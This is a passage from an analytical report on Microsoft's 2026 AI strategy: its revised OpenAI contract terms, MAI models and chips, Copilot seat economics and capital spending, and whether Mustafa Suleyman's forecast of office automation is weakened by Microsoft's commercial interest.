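In return, Microsoft gave up its right of first refusal on OpenAI's computing, so OpenAI could buy new computing from another cloud company without offering Microsoft the contract first. Microsoft also lost any claim to OpenAI's consumer devices, and OpenAI could serve American national security customers on any cloud.

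Microsoft would still have lost its exclusive rights and its share of OpenAI's revenue once a panel verified that AGI had arrived. These terms were in force when Suleyman predicted "professional-grade AGI" in his interview.

Two weeks after the interview, on 27 February 2026, OpenAI announced new funding and a partnership with Amazon. In a joint statement, Microsoft and OpenAI said that neither changed their October terms, including the definition of AGI (OpenAI, 2026). They said Azure would remain the only cloud for OpenAI's "stateless" APIs, which handle each request without remembering earlier ones, but this exclusivity ended two months later.

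### The amendment of April 2026

On 27 April 2026 the companies changed the contract again. Microsoft announced that its licence would still run through 2032 but would no longer be exclusive, and that OpenAI could sell all its products through any cloud provider. Azure would normally get them first. In exchange, Microsoft would stop paying OpenAI a share of the revenue from OpenAI products it resells, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Breaks Free From Exclusive AI Pact With Microsoft* (2026).

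OpenAI's payments to Microsoft continue through 2030, unless they reach a cap first. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* puts them at 20% of revenue, and the companies have not disclosed the cap. The payments are now "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and noted that The Verge had reached the same conclusion.

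| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft building AGI | Restricted | Allowed | Allowed |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | To 2030, at risk if AGI arrived | To 2032, even after AGI | To 2032, but not exclusive |
| Clouds that could offer OpenAI's API | Azure | Azure until AGI, with exceptions | Any |
| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft | To 2030 | Until a panel verified AGI | To 2030, with a cap |
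| Microsoft's payments to OpenAI | Yes | Yes | None |

Microsoft gave up the chance to collect a fifth of OpenAI's revenue without limit if AI transforms the economy before 2030, and OpenAI gave up the chance to end the payments by achieving AGI. OpenAI's president said in September 2026 that he thought "we're there", but by then the payments no longer depended on whether OpenAI had achieved AGI. The April announcement did not mention the October limits on computing power or the rights to research methods, so it is unclear whether they still apply.

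The amendment probably made self-sufficiency more valuable to Microsoft. While Azure was the only cloud selling OpenAI's API, Microsoft could offer models that its rivals lacked. Once Amazon could sell the same models, Microsoft needed to train its own to offer anything different.

### The MAI models

Microsoft set up its superintelligence team nine days after signing the October agreement. Suleyman told Axios at the time that the team would take "a good year or two" to produce frontier models, which implies a date between November 2026 and November 2027.

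The team's first large release came on 2 June 2026, when Suleyman (2026) announced seven MAI models for reasoning, programming, images, transcription and speech in *Building a hill-climbing machine*. The seven apparently included cheaper "Flash" versions of the image and voice models, though the Flash voice model was not yet out.

The Microsoft model that matters most for office work is MAI-Thinking-1, a medium-sized reasoning model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers. It scored 97% on AIME, an American mathematics competition for school students, and people in Microsoft's blind comparisons preferred it to Claude Sonnet 4.6. On Decoder a few days later, Suleyman called it "roughly on par with Opus 4.6" on benchmarks, but added that Microsoft had not yet used it at scale. He also compared the programming model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, with Sonnet 4.6, whereas the written announcement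 had compared it with Haiku. Anthropic's three main sizes of Claude model are, from smallest to largest, Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, so both of his spoken comparisons were one size more flattering than the written ones. His comparisons could be accurate, but the written ones are safer to rely on.

Microsoft also offered to adapt these models to each customer through a service it calls Frontier Tuning, which uses reinforcement learning to train a model on the company's own workflows. Suleyman reported that a version tuned for Excel matched GPT-5.4 while being up to ten times as efficient. An accounting firm might get more value from a cheap model that excels at its own spreadsheets than from a frontier model with broader abilities. But GPT-5.4 was no longer OpenAI's best model by June, and Excel is only part of an accountant's job.

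*Microsoft swaps in its own AI over OpenAI in some apps* (Stan, 2026) reported that by July Microsoft had begun moving some features in its own products from OpenAI's and Anthropic's models to MAI.

On 15 October Microsoft announced MAI-Base-2, a much larger model that had just finished pre-training, the costly first stage of training. 凤凰网's *微软AI负责人：自研模型MAI-Base-2性能超OpenAI同类，算力仅其四分之一* (2026), citing Business Insider, reported that Suleyman told staff the same day that it outperformed the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. He said training it took a quarter of the computing power used for the OpenAI model, and a twelfth of what a similar DeepSeek model would have needed.

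MAI-Base-2 is so economical partly because it is a "mixture of experts", a model divided into many parts, only a few of which process any given piece of text. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the internal numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 80 billion at a time, or just under 3%. Other laboratories use the same design, so it can't account for the whole saving over their models.

Microsoft AI released seven more models on 17 November, and most of its claims about them concerned price. *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) reports that MAI Code 2 achieves 98% of GPT-6.1 Sol's coding quality at roughly two-fifths of the price, and 96% of Claude Opus 5.5's performance at a twentieth of the price. MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a security benchmark at less than 2% of the cost per task.

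A slightly less accurate model can still save a company money if its failures are easy to find. Suppose Opus 5.5 solves 80 of 100 programming problems and MAI Code 2, which is cheaper, solves 77. If a computer can test the answers, a company could give every problem to MAI Code 2, send the 23 failures to Opus, and pay about 28% of what Opus would charge for all 100. This works much less well for legal advice, because someone has to find the failures first.

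### Chips, data and staff

Microsoft has also designed its own chip, Maia 200. Suleyman told Patel that it was 30% cheaper than Nvidia's GB200 inside Microsoft's clusters, and that MAI-Thinking-1, which his team designed to suit the chip, delivered 1.4 times the performance per watt on top of that. Performance per watt affects only the electricity and cooling, so the two figures can't be multiplied to show that the cost falls by half. The same work would need about 29% less power, which matters when electricity limits how much computing a company can install.

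But in the June announcement Suleyman also boasted of a new cluster of Nvidia GB200s. His definition of self-sufficiency allows Microsoft to become independent of OpenAI while still depending on Nvidia.

Many laboratories use a shortcut called distillation, in which a new model learns from a stronger model's answers. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's technology but says it trained the MAI models without distilling anyone's models. Suleyman's reasons were that a student model may never surpass its teacher, and that a team learns to build every component only by building it. The October contract may have given Microsoft another reason, because it limited computing power only for models that used OpenAI's technology. But when Patel asked about legal concerns, Suleyman said Microsoft had none.

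The June announcement described the training data as "clean and appropriately licensed". But when Patel asked whether Microsoft had paid for all of it, Suleyman said much of it came from the open web "in the normal way" and that Microsoft had filtered it carefully. Microsoft does not rely on OpenAI for this data, but it still relies on many writers and publishers, some of whom object to the use of their work.

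By August, Ali Farhadi, who previously ran the Allen Institute for AI, had taken over the superintelligence team under Suleyman. Foley (2026) reported in *Microsoft 2.5* that he described self-sufficiency as a long-term mission.

### What Microsoft still gets from others

In June, Suleyman said that OpenAI still made the best models in the world and that they were "powering the majority of what we do". Microsoft has since spread its work across more models, not all of them its own. *AI: Microsoft's Copilot evolving to 'a Costco of AI'* (Parekh, 2026) describes how Copilot went from using only OpenAI's models to a system that sends each task to OpenAI, Anthropic or Microsoft. After customers complained that Copilot was buggy and poor at automating work in Excel and PowerPoint, the executive Charles Lamanna had proposed paying Anthropic in the summer of 2025, an idea he said was "heresy" at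 the time.

Buying from Anthropic makes Microsoft less dependent on OpenAI but not self-sufficient. Suppose OpenAI's models once handled all of Copilot's requests and now handle 50%, with Anthropic's handling 40% and Microsoft's own MAI models 10%. Dependence on OpenAI would have halved, but other companies' models would still handle 90% of requests. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published the real shares, which would be the best single measure of its progress toward self-sufficiency.

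OpenAI is also one of Microsoft's largest customers. *"Around 70%" of Microsoft's AI business still depends ENTIRELY on OpenAI* (Corden, 2026) reported an analysis of company filings that found about 70% of Microsoft's AI revenue came from OpenAI. Better MAI models could reduce Microsoft's use of OpenAI's technology but would do little to reduce its reliance on OpenAI's purchases.

### How far behind the frontier

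According to Lichtenberg, Suleyman said at the conference on 7 December that Microsoft was "like two months behind, maybe three months behind the absolute frontier". The accuracy of that estimate depends on what he was comparing.

His own remarks in June implied a slightly longer gap. Anthropic had released Opus 4.6 in February, so if MAI-Thinking-1 matched it, Microsoft was about four months behind. Microsoft may have been further behind in practice, because offices were already using Opus 4.6 and were not yet using MAI-Thinking-1. In mid-November, Microsoft's website still listed MAI-Thinking-1 as its general reasoning model, although OpenAI had gone from GPT-5.5 to GPT-6.1 since June.

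MAI-Base-2 is much closer to the frontier, and it can be compared with other models on a common measure. On 22 November OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories publish their models' log-perplexity on a shared test. Log-perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word. It is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gives to the correct token, so lower is better. Faisal (2026) reports in *Microsoft Puts Its Own AI on OpenAI's Scoreboard* that Suleyman responded the same day with 0.819 for Microsoft's model.

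| Model | Log-perplexity on OpenAI's test | Typical probability given to the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| MAI-Base-2 | 0.819 | 44% |
| OpenAI's newest | below 0.8 | above 45% |

The last column converts the scores on the assumption that they use natural logarithms. On this measure, Microsoft had covered at most about 83% of the distance from GPT-4 to OpenAI's newest models. Suleyman described the result as "in the same ballpark" as the base model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. Five weeks earlier, he had told staff that Microsoft's was better. The private tests may have used different text. A base model also needs further training to become an agent that can close a company's books, and two models that predict text equally well can differ a good deal at that work.

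Outside rankings provide more evidence about Microsoft's image and speech models than about its ability to do office work. In June Suleyman said its image model ranked second in the world and its transcription model first. But none of the top scores on the professional tests described earlier, from GDPval to Harvey's legal tasks, belonged to an MAI model, though some of those tests may not have included one. Until they do, there is little basis for estimating how many months behind Microsoft is in legal or accounting work.

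Even a three-month gap would make little difference to the February forecast. If the length of task that AI can handle doubles every four months, as METR found for recent models, a lead of two to three months means the best models can handle tasks 1.4 to 1.7 times as long as Microsoft's models can. Many customers would accept that difference for a much lower price.

Suleyman also said in December that Microsoft was behind "deliberately", because being at the absolute frontier costs so much. He had already made a similar argument in 2025, before the contract allowed Microsoft to compete fully. In an interview quoted by Windows Central, he said that building the best model first was "very, very expensive" and would duplicate OpenAI's work. The November releases, which competed mainly on price, also fit that strategy.

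It fits badly with what he said in between. In February he wanted models "at the absolute frontier". In June he said it would "take time for us to truly get to the absolute frontier", and that building a great laboratory would probably take another two or three years. That suggests Microsoft can't get there yet. His claim about MAI-Base-2 also weakens the argument from cost, because if Microsoft can train a comparable model with a quarter of OpenAI's computing power, it should be able to reach the frontier more cheaply than anyone else.

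Both explanations are probably partly true. A team that started in November 2025 could hardly have overtaken OpenAI within a year, and Microsoft had little need to try because its licence to OpenAI's models runs until 2032. Microsoft could show that the delay was a choice by leading an independent benchmark, even briefly.

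## Microsoft's commercial interest in the forecast

Microsoft can profit from office automation whoever trains the models, because it sells office software and rents out the computers that AI runs on. Suleyman's forecast is also good publicity for his employer. How much this should lower confidence in the forecast depends on how much Microsoft stands to gain and on what Suleyman may know that outsiders don't.

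### Copilot and agents

Most large employers already pay for Microsoft 365, the subscription that includes Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams. Suleyman said on Decoder in June that 493 of the 500 largest companies store and process most of their data on Microsoft's systems. Employers buy Microsoft 365 Copilot as an additional licence, with one "seat" per user. The list price is $30 per user per month, but many customers get 20% to 40% off (Foley, 2026, *Microsoft*).

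When Suleyman gave his interview, Microsoft's latest count was 15 million Copilot seats, or about 3% of its more than 450 million Microsoft 365 seats. On its July earnings call, Microsoft (2026) reported over 30 million. That is still the newest figure, because Nadella declined to update it in October, as Wheatley (2026) reported in *Microsoft's stock rises on solid earnings and revenue beat*. Millward (2026) reported in *Microsoft Q1 Earnings* that Nadella did say daily users had risen by nearly 50% in a quarter and automated tasks had nearly doubled since July. Without a starting number, neither figure shows how much work Copilot does.

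Other factors could explain why the number of seats doubled, so it would be a mistake to credit the forecast. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Azure Tops $100 Billion As Microsoft Reports FY26 Q4 Results* (2026) points out that large deals tend to close in the last quarter of Microsoft's financial year, which ends in June, when customers can get discounts. Microsoft was also spending more on advertising Copilot, as Microsoft (2026) told investors in April, and the product had improved.

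Microsoft's newer offer is a $99 bundle called E7, which combines Copilot with Agent 365, a system for tracking and controlling a company's agents. By July, customers had bought millions of E7 seats and registered nearly 40 million agents. Office 365 for IT Pros asks how many of those agents do useful work and how many are experiments.

In July Microsoft also began charging for some agent work by usage, which lets it earn money from agents even where they replace people. A firm with 1,000 employees on E7 pays about $1.19 million a year for seats, and Microsoft would lose $594,000 of that if automation let the firm halve its staff. When Microsoft charged only by the seat, its best outcome was for AI to do more of the tasks while customers kept all their staff, which is roughly what Suleyman said in June he had meant.

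Angelo quoted Suleyman as saying that creating a model would be "like creating a podcast or writing a blog". This remark is closer to a sales pitch than the forecast is, because Microsoft sells tools for building custom AI through a service called Foundry. Foundry had 100,000 customers in July, and its revenue had more than doubled in a year.

In the same month, though, Microsoft launched a division called Frontier Co., which will place 6,000 engineers and industry specialists with customers to build AI systems. Suleyman was talking about the future, but in 2026 adapting AI to a company still took skilled work. Wayne Roye, who runs a New York firm that sells Microsoft's products, told Millward that he saw more value in building repeatable systems than in customising agents for each organisation.

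### What more Copilot seats would be worth

The revenue at stake is easy to estimate:

annual revenue = Microsoft 365 seats × share with Copilot × monthly price × 12

Microsoft hasn't given an exact total for Microsoft 365 seats since January. Office 365 for IT Pros estimates about 464 million, based on the January figure and the usual growth rate.

| Share of seats with Copilot | Copilot seats | Annual revenue at list price | With a 30% discount |
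|---|---|---|---|
| 6.5% (July 2026) | 30 million | $10.8 billion | $7.6 billion |
| 10% | 46 million | $16.7 billion | $11.7 billion |
| 25% | 116 million | $41.8 billion | $29.2 billion |
| 50% | 232 million | $83.5 billion | $58.5 billion |

At list price, raising the share of seats with Copilot from today's level to a quarter would bring Microsoft another $31 billion a year, about 9% of its total revenue in the year to June 2026. Each percentage point adds about $1.7 billion a year, so a forecast could be valuable to Microsoft even if it persuaded few employers.

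Microsoft probably can't reach the higher rows at $30. Much of the recent growth in Microsoft 365 has come from small businesses and "frontline" staff, such as shop workers and nurses. Employers are less likely to buy an office assistant for people who rarely sit at a desk.

Azure matters more to Microsoft than Copilot does. It brought in $33.17 billion between July and September 2026, more than the extra Copilot seats in the example would bring in a year. Azure also earns money when a competitor's AI does the work. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reported that Anthropic had committed to spend at least $44.9 billion on Microsoft's computing by May 2033.

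### Capital spending

Microsoft has to persuade investors as well as customers, because it is building data centres on a scale that only much greater use of AI could justify. The figures below come from Microsoft's April and July calls and its *FY27 Q1*, except for the latest capital expenditure figure, which Herrera reported.

| | January–March 2026 | April–June 2026 | July–September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
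| Total revenue | $82.9 billion | $90.0 billion | $92.3 billion |
| Azure growth over a year earlier | 40% | 43% | 48% |
| Capital expenditure | $31.9 billion | $41 billion | $45.2 billion |
| Paid Copilot seats | Over 20 million | Over 30 million | Not disclosed |

Amy Hood, Microsoft's chief financial officer, expected capital expenditure to reach about $170 billion in calendar 2026. She had planned $190 billion, but most of the difference comes from an accounting change that removes some data-centre leases from the total (Huamani, 2026, *Microsoft beats Wall Street expectations with $90B in revenue*).

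Microsoft's AI revenue was much smaller. In April, the date of the latest figure, it was running at $37 billion a year, up 123% from a year earlier. If it kept growing at that rate, it would pass $80 billion a year in spring 2027. Comparing it with the $170 billion is a little unfair, since data centres last for decades and also do work unrelated to AI.

The processors inside them don't last nearly as long. About three-quarters of the latest quarter's spending went on short-lived equipment, mainly processors, according to *微软最新财报出炉* (陆, 2026). Office automation that arrived in 2035 would come too late to pay for chips bought in 2026. Investors therefore care about when automation will arrive as well as whether it will, and Suleyman's forecast of 12 to 18 months is very convenient for Microsoft.

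Investors also seem to have been sceptical when Suleyman gave the forecast. Bryan Hayes of Zacks Investment Research told Huamani in July that "for the first time in three quarters" the market seemed willing to accept that the spending was buying something real, which implies that it had not been willing to in February.

There is evidence against reading too much into this. In October Hood said that Microsoft still had more demand than it could supply, so it didn't need a forecast to find customers. She had said in July that Microsoft could buy fewer processors if demand weakened. When an analyst asked about the danger of building too much, Nadella said that everyone was reading a book about 1873, the year an American railway boom ended in a financial panic. Microsoft's leaders were apparently planning for the possibility of weak demand, so the company's future did not depend on Suleyman's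 date being right.

### The argument from interest

Some critics thought Suleyman was exaggerating. In Futurism, Landymore called his projections "extremely questionable", mainly because studies had found AI's output unreliable and its economic benefits doubtful. Michael Davis, writing for UTS (2026), came closer to accusing him of salesmanship. He put the forecast on the "AI hype train" and argued that people who hype AI exploit the vagueness of words like "intelligence" and "autonomy". Neither man used the word "marketing", but the suspicion behind Davis's criticism can be set out as an argument:

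1. Suleyman benefits if customers and investors believe his forecast.
2. People who benefit from being believed tend to overstate their case.
3. So his forecast deserves less weight than the same forecast from someone with nothing to gain.

The first premise is true of Microsoft, and probably of Suleyman's own division too. He told Patel that training frontier models was "a significant investment", which is much easier to justify if AI is about to do most office work. But belief in the forecast could also hurt sales. A customer who expects far better AI within 18 months might wait for it instead of signing a three-year contract for today's Copilot.

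The second premise is a generalisation with obvious exceptions. Nvidia's Jensen Huang has at least as much to gain from AI sales as Suleyman, yet he plays down the threat to jobs. Suleyman tends to be too optimistic about reliability, as the premise would predict, but sincere enthusiasts make the same mistake.

The conclusion does follow if both premises hold, but it doesn't show how much less weight to give the forecast. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, helps here. Let p be the probability a reader gave the forecast before hearing it, a the chance that Suleyman would make it if it were true, and b the chance that he would make it if it were false. After hearing it, the reader should believe it with probability

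pa / (pa + (1 − p)b)

To illustrate with invented numbers, a reader might initially give the forecast a 10% chance of being true. An independent expert might make such a forecast 60% of the time if it were true and 10% of the time if it were false, so hearing it from the expert would raise the reader's estimate to 40%. An executive with products to sell might make it 90% of the time if it were true and 60% of the time if it were false, which would raise the estimate to only about 14%. In general, a forecast is weaker evidence when the speaker would probably make it even if it were false. If the executive were equally likely to make it either way, it would be no evidence, and the estimate would stay at 10%.

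The reader's estimate doesn't fall below 10%, however, because a commercial interest is a reason to ignore Suleyman's word but isn't evidence that he is wrong. An argument that AI won't automate most office tasks by August 2027 needs evidence about AI and offices, such as test results or adoption figures. Critics can have interests too. Davis, for example, is an academic, and he joked that Suleyman's bell was probably tolling for academics as well.

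### What Suleyman knows and what he risks

Suleyman has a stake in the forecast, but he also sees models before their release, and he may have known in February what agents would be able to do by the summer. That is a reason to take him more seriously about AI's abilities than an outsider with the same incentives. However, when he defended such predictions to Patel in June, he cited public trends, saying the predictions were "very grounded" in more than a decade of improving performance and growing computation. He was responding to doubts about the evidence, not about his motives.

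Inside knowledge should help even more in predicting adoption, since Microsoft can see how millions of people use its software. But Counts and colleagues published data from the week after the interview showing that people used Copilot mainly to look things up and polish text. Microsoft has not published any evidence that its customers were close to full automation in February.

A failed forecast would also damage Suleyman's credibility, which should discourage him from exaggerating. His credibility matters to Microsoft because its customers sign long contracts, and Nadella calls selling to large companies a "decadelong" business. But the forecast drew publicity immediately, while any embarrassment would not come until August 2027. The vague wording would also limit the damage, because Suleyman can say, as he did in June, that people misunderstood him.

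Davis noted that ten days before the interview appeared, Suleyman had warned against overhyping AI. He was talking about Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that Elon Musk had linked to the singularity, the point at which AI's progress escapes human control. This suggests that Suleyman doesn't promote every exciting claim about AI, but the evidence is weak because Moltbook wasn't a Microsoft product and he lost nothing by being sceptical about it.

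A stronger objection to the idea that the forecast was marketing is that it risks public hostility. Telling lawyers and accountants that a machine will soon do most of their work is a poor way to sell them an assistant, and it gives politicians a reason to regulate or tax the seller. But employers buy Copilot, and a finance director may find the same message attractive. If the forecast was a sales pitch, it suited investors and finance directors better than the people who would use the product.

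### Microsoft's own workforce

If Microsoft expected AI to automate most office tasks by August 2027, its own offices would be an obvious place to start. Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs in 2025, but Angelo notes that it did not give AI as the reason. In a memo that July, Nadella wrote that the company had to "reimagine our mission for a new era", which may refer to AI but is too vague to tell.

More people left in 2026. Microsoft told investors in July about a voluntary retirement programme and severance payments at Xbox, but did not say how many people had gone. In late October the Chinese business news site Yicai, which published 陆's article, reported in a headline that a voluntary departure plan covered nearly three in ten employees. That presumably refers to employees who could apply, and far fewer may leave.

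Microsoft was still hiring. In its annual reports, it listed about 228,000 employees in both June 2024 and June 2025, and by June 2026 the number had fallen by 2%, or roughly 4,600. Since it cut 15,000 jobs, it must have hired at least 10,000 people over those two years, plus replacements for anyone who left for other reasons. Revenue per employee rose by about 20% in the second year, but this isn't a good measure of automation because much of the new revenue came from Azure, which can grow by adding more machines.

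There is less evidence about how Microsoft's staff use AI. Landymore cites Nadella's 2025 claim that AI helped write more than a quarter of the company's code. The share is probably much higher now, because the newest coding agents came out after he made the claim.

In June, 14 months before the forecast's deadline, people were still managing projects on the team that builds Microsoft's AI, according to Suleyman's own description. The team worked in the office four days a week, in cycles of six to eight weeks, and met in person for a week at the end of each cycle to review its work and plan the next. He put a "directly responsible individual" in charge of each project, a role that covers a large part of a project manager's job and that he described as exhausting, "literally all-in 24 hours a day". He also evidently still had a chief of staff. None of this contradicts a forecast for August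 2027.

Nadella emphasizes people more than Suleyman did in February. He told investors in July that Microsoft's first goal was to ensure that AI "empowers every person, amplifying their agency and ambition", and he repeated the theme in October. He has not been entirely consistent. In June, according to Windows Central, he suggested that companies should treat AI agents like employees. Microsoft charges for each person who uses its software, so Nadella's message also suits the company. Readers who discount Suleyman's forecast because of Microsoft's interests therefore have the same reason to discount Nadella's reassurance.
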